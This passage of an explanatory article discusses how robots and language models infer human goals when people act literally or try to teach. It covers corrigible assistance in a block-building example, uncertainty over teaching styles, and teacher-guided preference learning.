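Model 1's probabilities match the proportions in the data exactly, though. It scores lower in this example only because the learner makes a second error, starting from even odds when six of the nine observations came from people with goal B. If the learner started with a probability of 2/3 for B, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 would score 0.128. So improving one part of a learner's assumptions can make its inferences worse while another part is still wrong. It is unknown whether this is what went wrong with the tiles. A developer who has data with known goals can avoid the problem by choosing the model that recovers those goals best, although Milli and Dragan note that such models are harder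 to fit.

### A literal robot that nobody can correct

The literal assumption can also leave a person with no way to get what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with a human and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one before the robot adds the last. The shape can be wide, with both new blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top.

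Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability b. A literal human who wants the wide shape always puts a block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape does so half of the time. After seeing a block at the side, a literal robot gives the wide shape a probability of 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, this is 1/3, so the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its own block on top. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, so they build the tall shape either way. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, however rational the robot believes the human to be.

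A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would put their block on top, because a block at the side could be misunderstood. It therefore takes a block at the side as a request for the wide shape, so the human can get either shape without extra effort. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces the best possible result if every goal has its own signal and no signal carries a penalty. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. When people lost points for taking detours, for example, teaching lowered their scores.

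Lazarski and Fisac also respond to the worry about misjudging people, arguing that a pedagogic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But control is useful only to someone who knows how the robot will respond. Suppose b = 0.2 is accurate, so a fifth of people want the wide shape. The literal robot always ends up with the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pedagogic robot is always right with pedagogic humans, but only 60% of the time with literal humans, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. It does better overall only if more than half of people are pedagogic.

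However, someone who works with the robot every day could learn the signal, whereas practice wouldn't help them get the wide shape from the literal robot. The case for a pedagogic learner is therefore stronger for a machine with regular users than for one that learns from strangers' recordings. The paper tests its method only on this block example, without human participants, so it doesn't show how quickly people would learn such a signal.

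### Staying unsure about the teacher

A learner can give some probability to each assumption. In the park, it could suppose that 70% of people are pedagogic. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person takes the pavement with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. After seeing someone take the pavement, the learner gives "allowed" a probability of 0.15/1.15, or 13%, which is between the literal learner's 1/3 and the pedagogic learner's 0. If the 70% is accurate, this learner's decisions are on average at least as good as those of either other learner.

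An uncertain learner can also recover from a mistake. Suppose nobody walks on forbidden grass, and the same person takes the pavement on Monday and the grass on Tuesday. The purely pedagogic learner can't explain this, because it became certain on Monday that the grass was forbidden. The uncertain learner concludes that the grass is allowed and that the person wasn't teaching on Monday.

However, a learner's uncertainty covers only the possibilities its developer thought to include. The mixed model of the tile paths allowed for both teaching and ordinary behaviour but still didn't improve the learner's guesses. Milli and Dragan raise the idea of estimating how pedagogic each person is, but the test they report uses the same mixture for everyone. Individual estimates might do better, because the proportions that best fit each participant varied widely and tended towards the two extremes.

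Those estimates would be harder to make outside the laboratory, because the researchers already knew which colours were safe when they worked out how much each person was teaching. A deployed learner would have to infer both the person's goal and their way of teaching from the same behaviour. Someone who keeps returning to an orange tile might be teaching, or might just like orange. A few practice tasks with known goals could help the learner tell teaching from preference, if people behave the same way in the real task.

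Language models have trouble adjusting to individuals too. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed incomplete instructions from two speakers. "Pragmatic Pia" relied on the listener to fill the gaps from context. With "Literal Lisa", the most plausible interpretation in context was often wrong, as feedback revealed.

| Model | Chose the contextual interpretation with Pia | Still chose it with Lisa when an error seemed likely |
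|---|---|---|
| GPT | 98% | 79% |
| Claude | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 70% |

Two of the models became somewhat less consistent, but they didn't switch to a different reading. People vary in the same way, with some keeping the contextual interpretation less confidently and others starting to guess. This may be the best anyone can do with an instruction that leaves out what they need to know, so the results don't necessarily mean the models failed to notice the difference between the speakers. But noticing that a person isn't choosing their words to be informative doesn't by itself reveal what they want.

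### Making the learner easier to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on the human teacher. People who can predict how a simple, literal learner will respond may teach it well enough that it doesn't need to guess their intentions.

The learner can help teachers by reporting what it knows. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) have the teacher pick two ways of doing a task and indicate which is better. Someone who knows the answer can choose more informative comparisons than the learner can. In simulations, learning took about half as many rounds when the comparisons were chosen by a teacher who knew exactly what the learner believed as when the learner chose them itself.

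Teachers lose this advantage if they don't know what the learner has already learned. Suppose one family member teaches a robot where the cutlery goes on Monday, and another teaches it where the mug goes on Thursday. When the first returns, they may waste time teaching it where the mug goes again. To prevent this, the learner can state a comparison of its own. Mirenzi and Admoni tested one kind of statement that summarises the learner's beliefs and another that is tailored to correct whatever the teacher is most wrong about.

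In their experiment, 101 people took turns with a simulated partner to teach a learner. The learner ended up closer to the true reward function with tailored statements than with summaries or no statements, but this result partly reflects the partner's teaching. In the rounds where people did the teaching, tailored statements were better than none but not better than summaries. So telling people what the learner knows does seem to help them, but the value of tailoring the message is less certain.

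This learner also reasons about its teacher, but only to decide what to tell them. It takes the teacher's comparisons at face value. If it misjudges what the teacher believes, it may say something unhelpful, but it doesn't draw a wrong conclusion about the goal, which is the mistake the pedagogic robot in the park makes.

A developer can also choose the situations in which people give their input. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can be consistent with several reward functions. Their algorithm first selects environments that complement each other and then selects feedback within them. Robots taught this way made better decisions in new environments than robots that received the same amount of feedback without this selection. The teacher was a program, and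 novices who choose situations for a robot tend to leave gaps, so choosing the situations may be better left to the system.

In a well-chosen situation, the learner may not need to know whether the person is teaching. If the pavement in the park were a long detour, a literal human in a hurry would take the grass whenever it was allowed, just as a pedagogic human would. A learner that saw either of them on the pavement would then infer that walking on the grass was not allowed, whether or not it assumed it was being taught.
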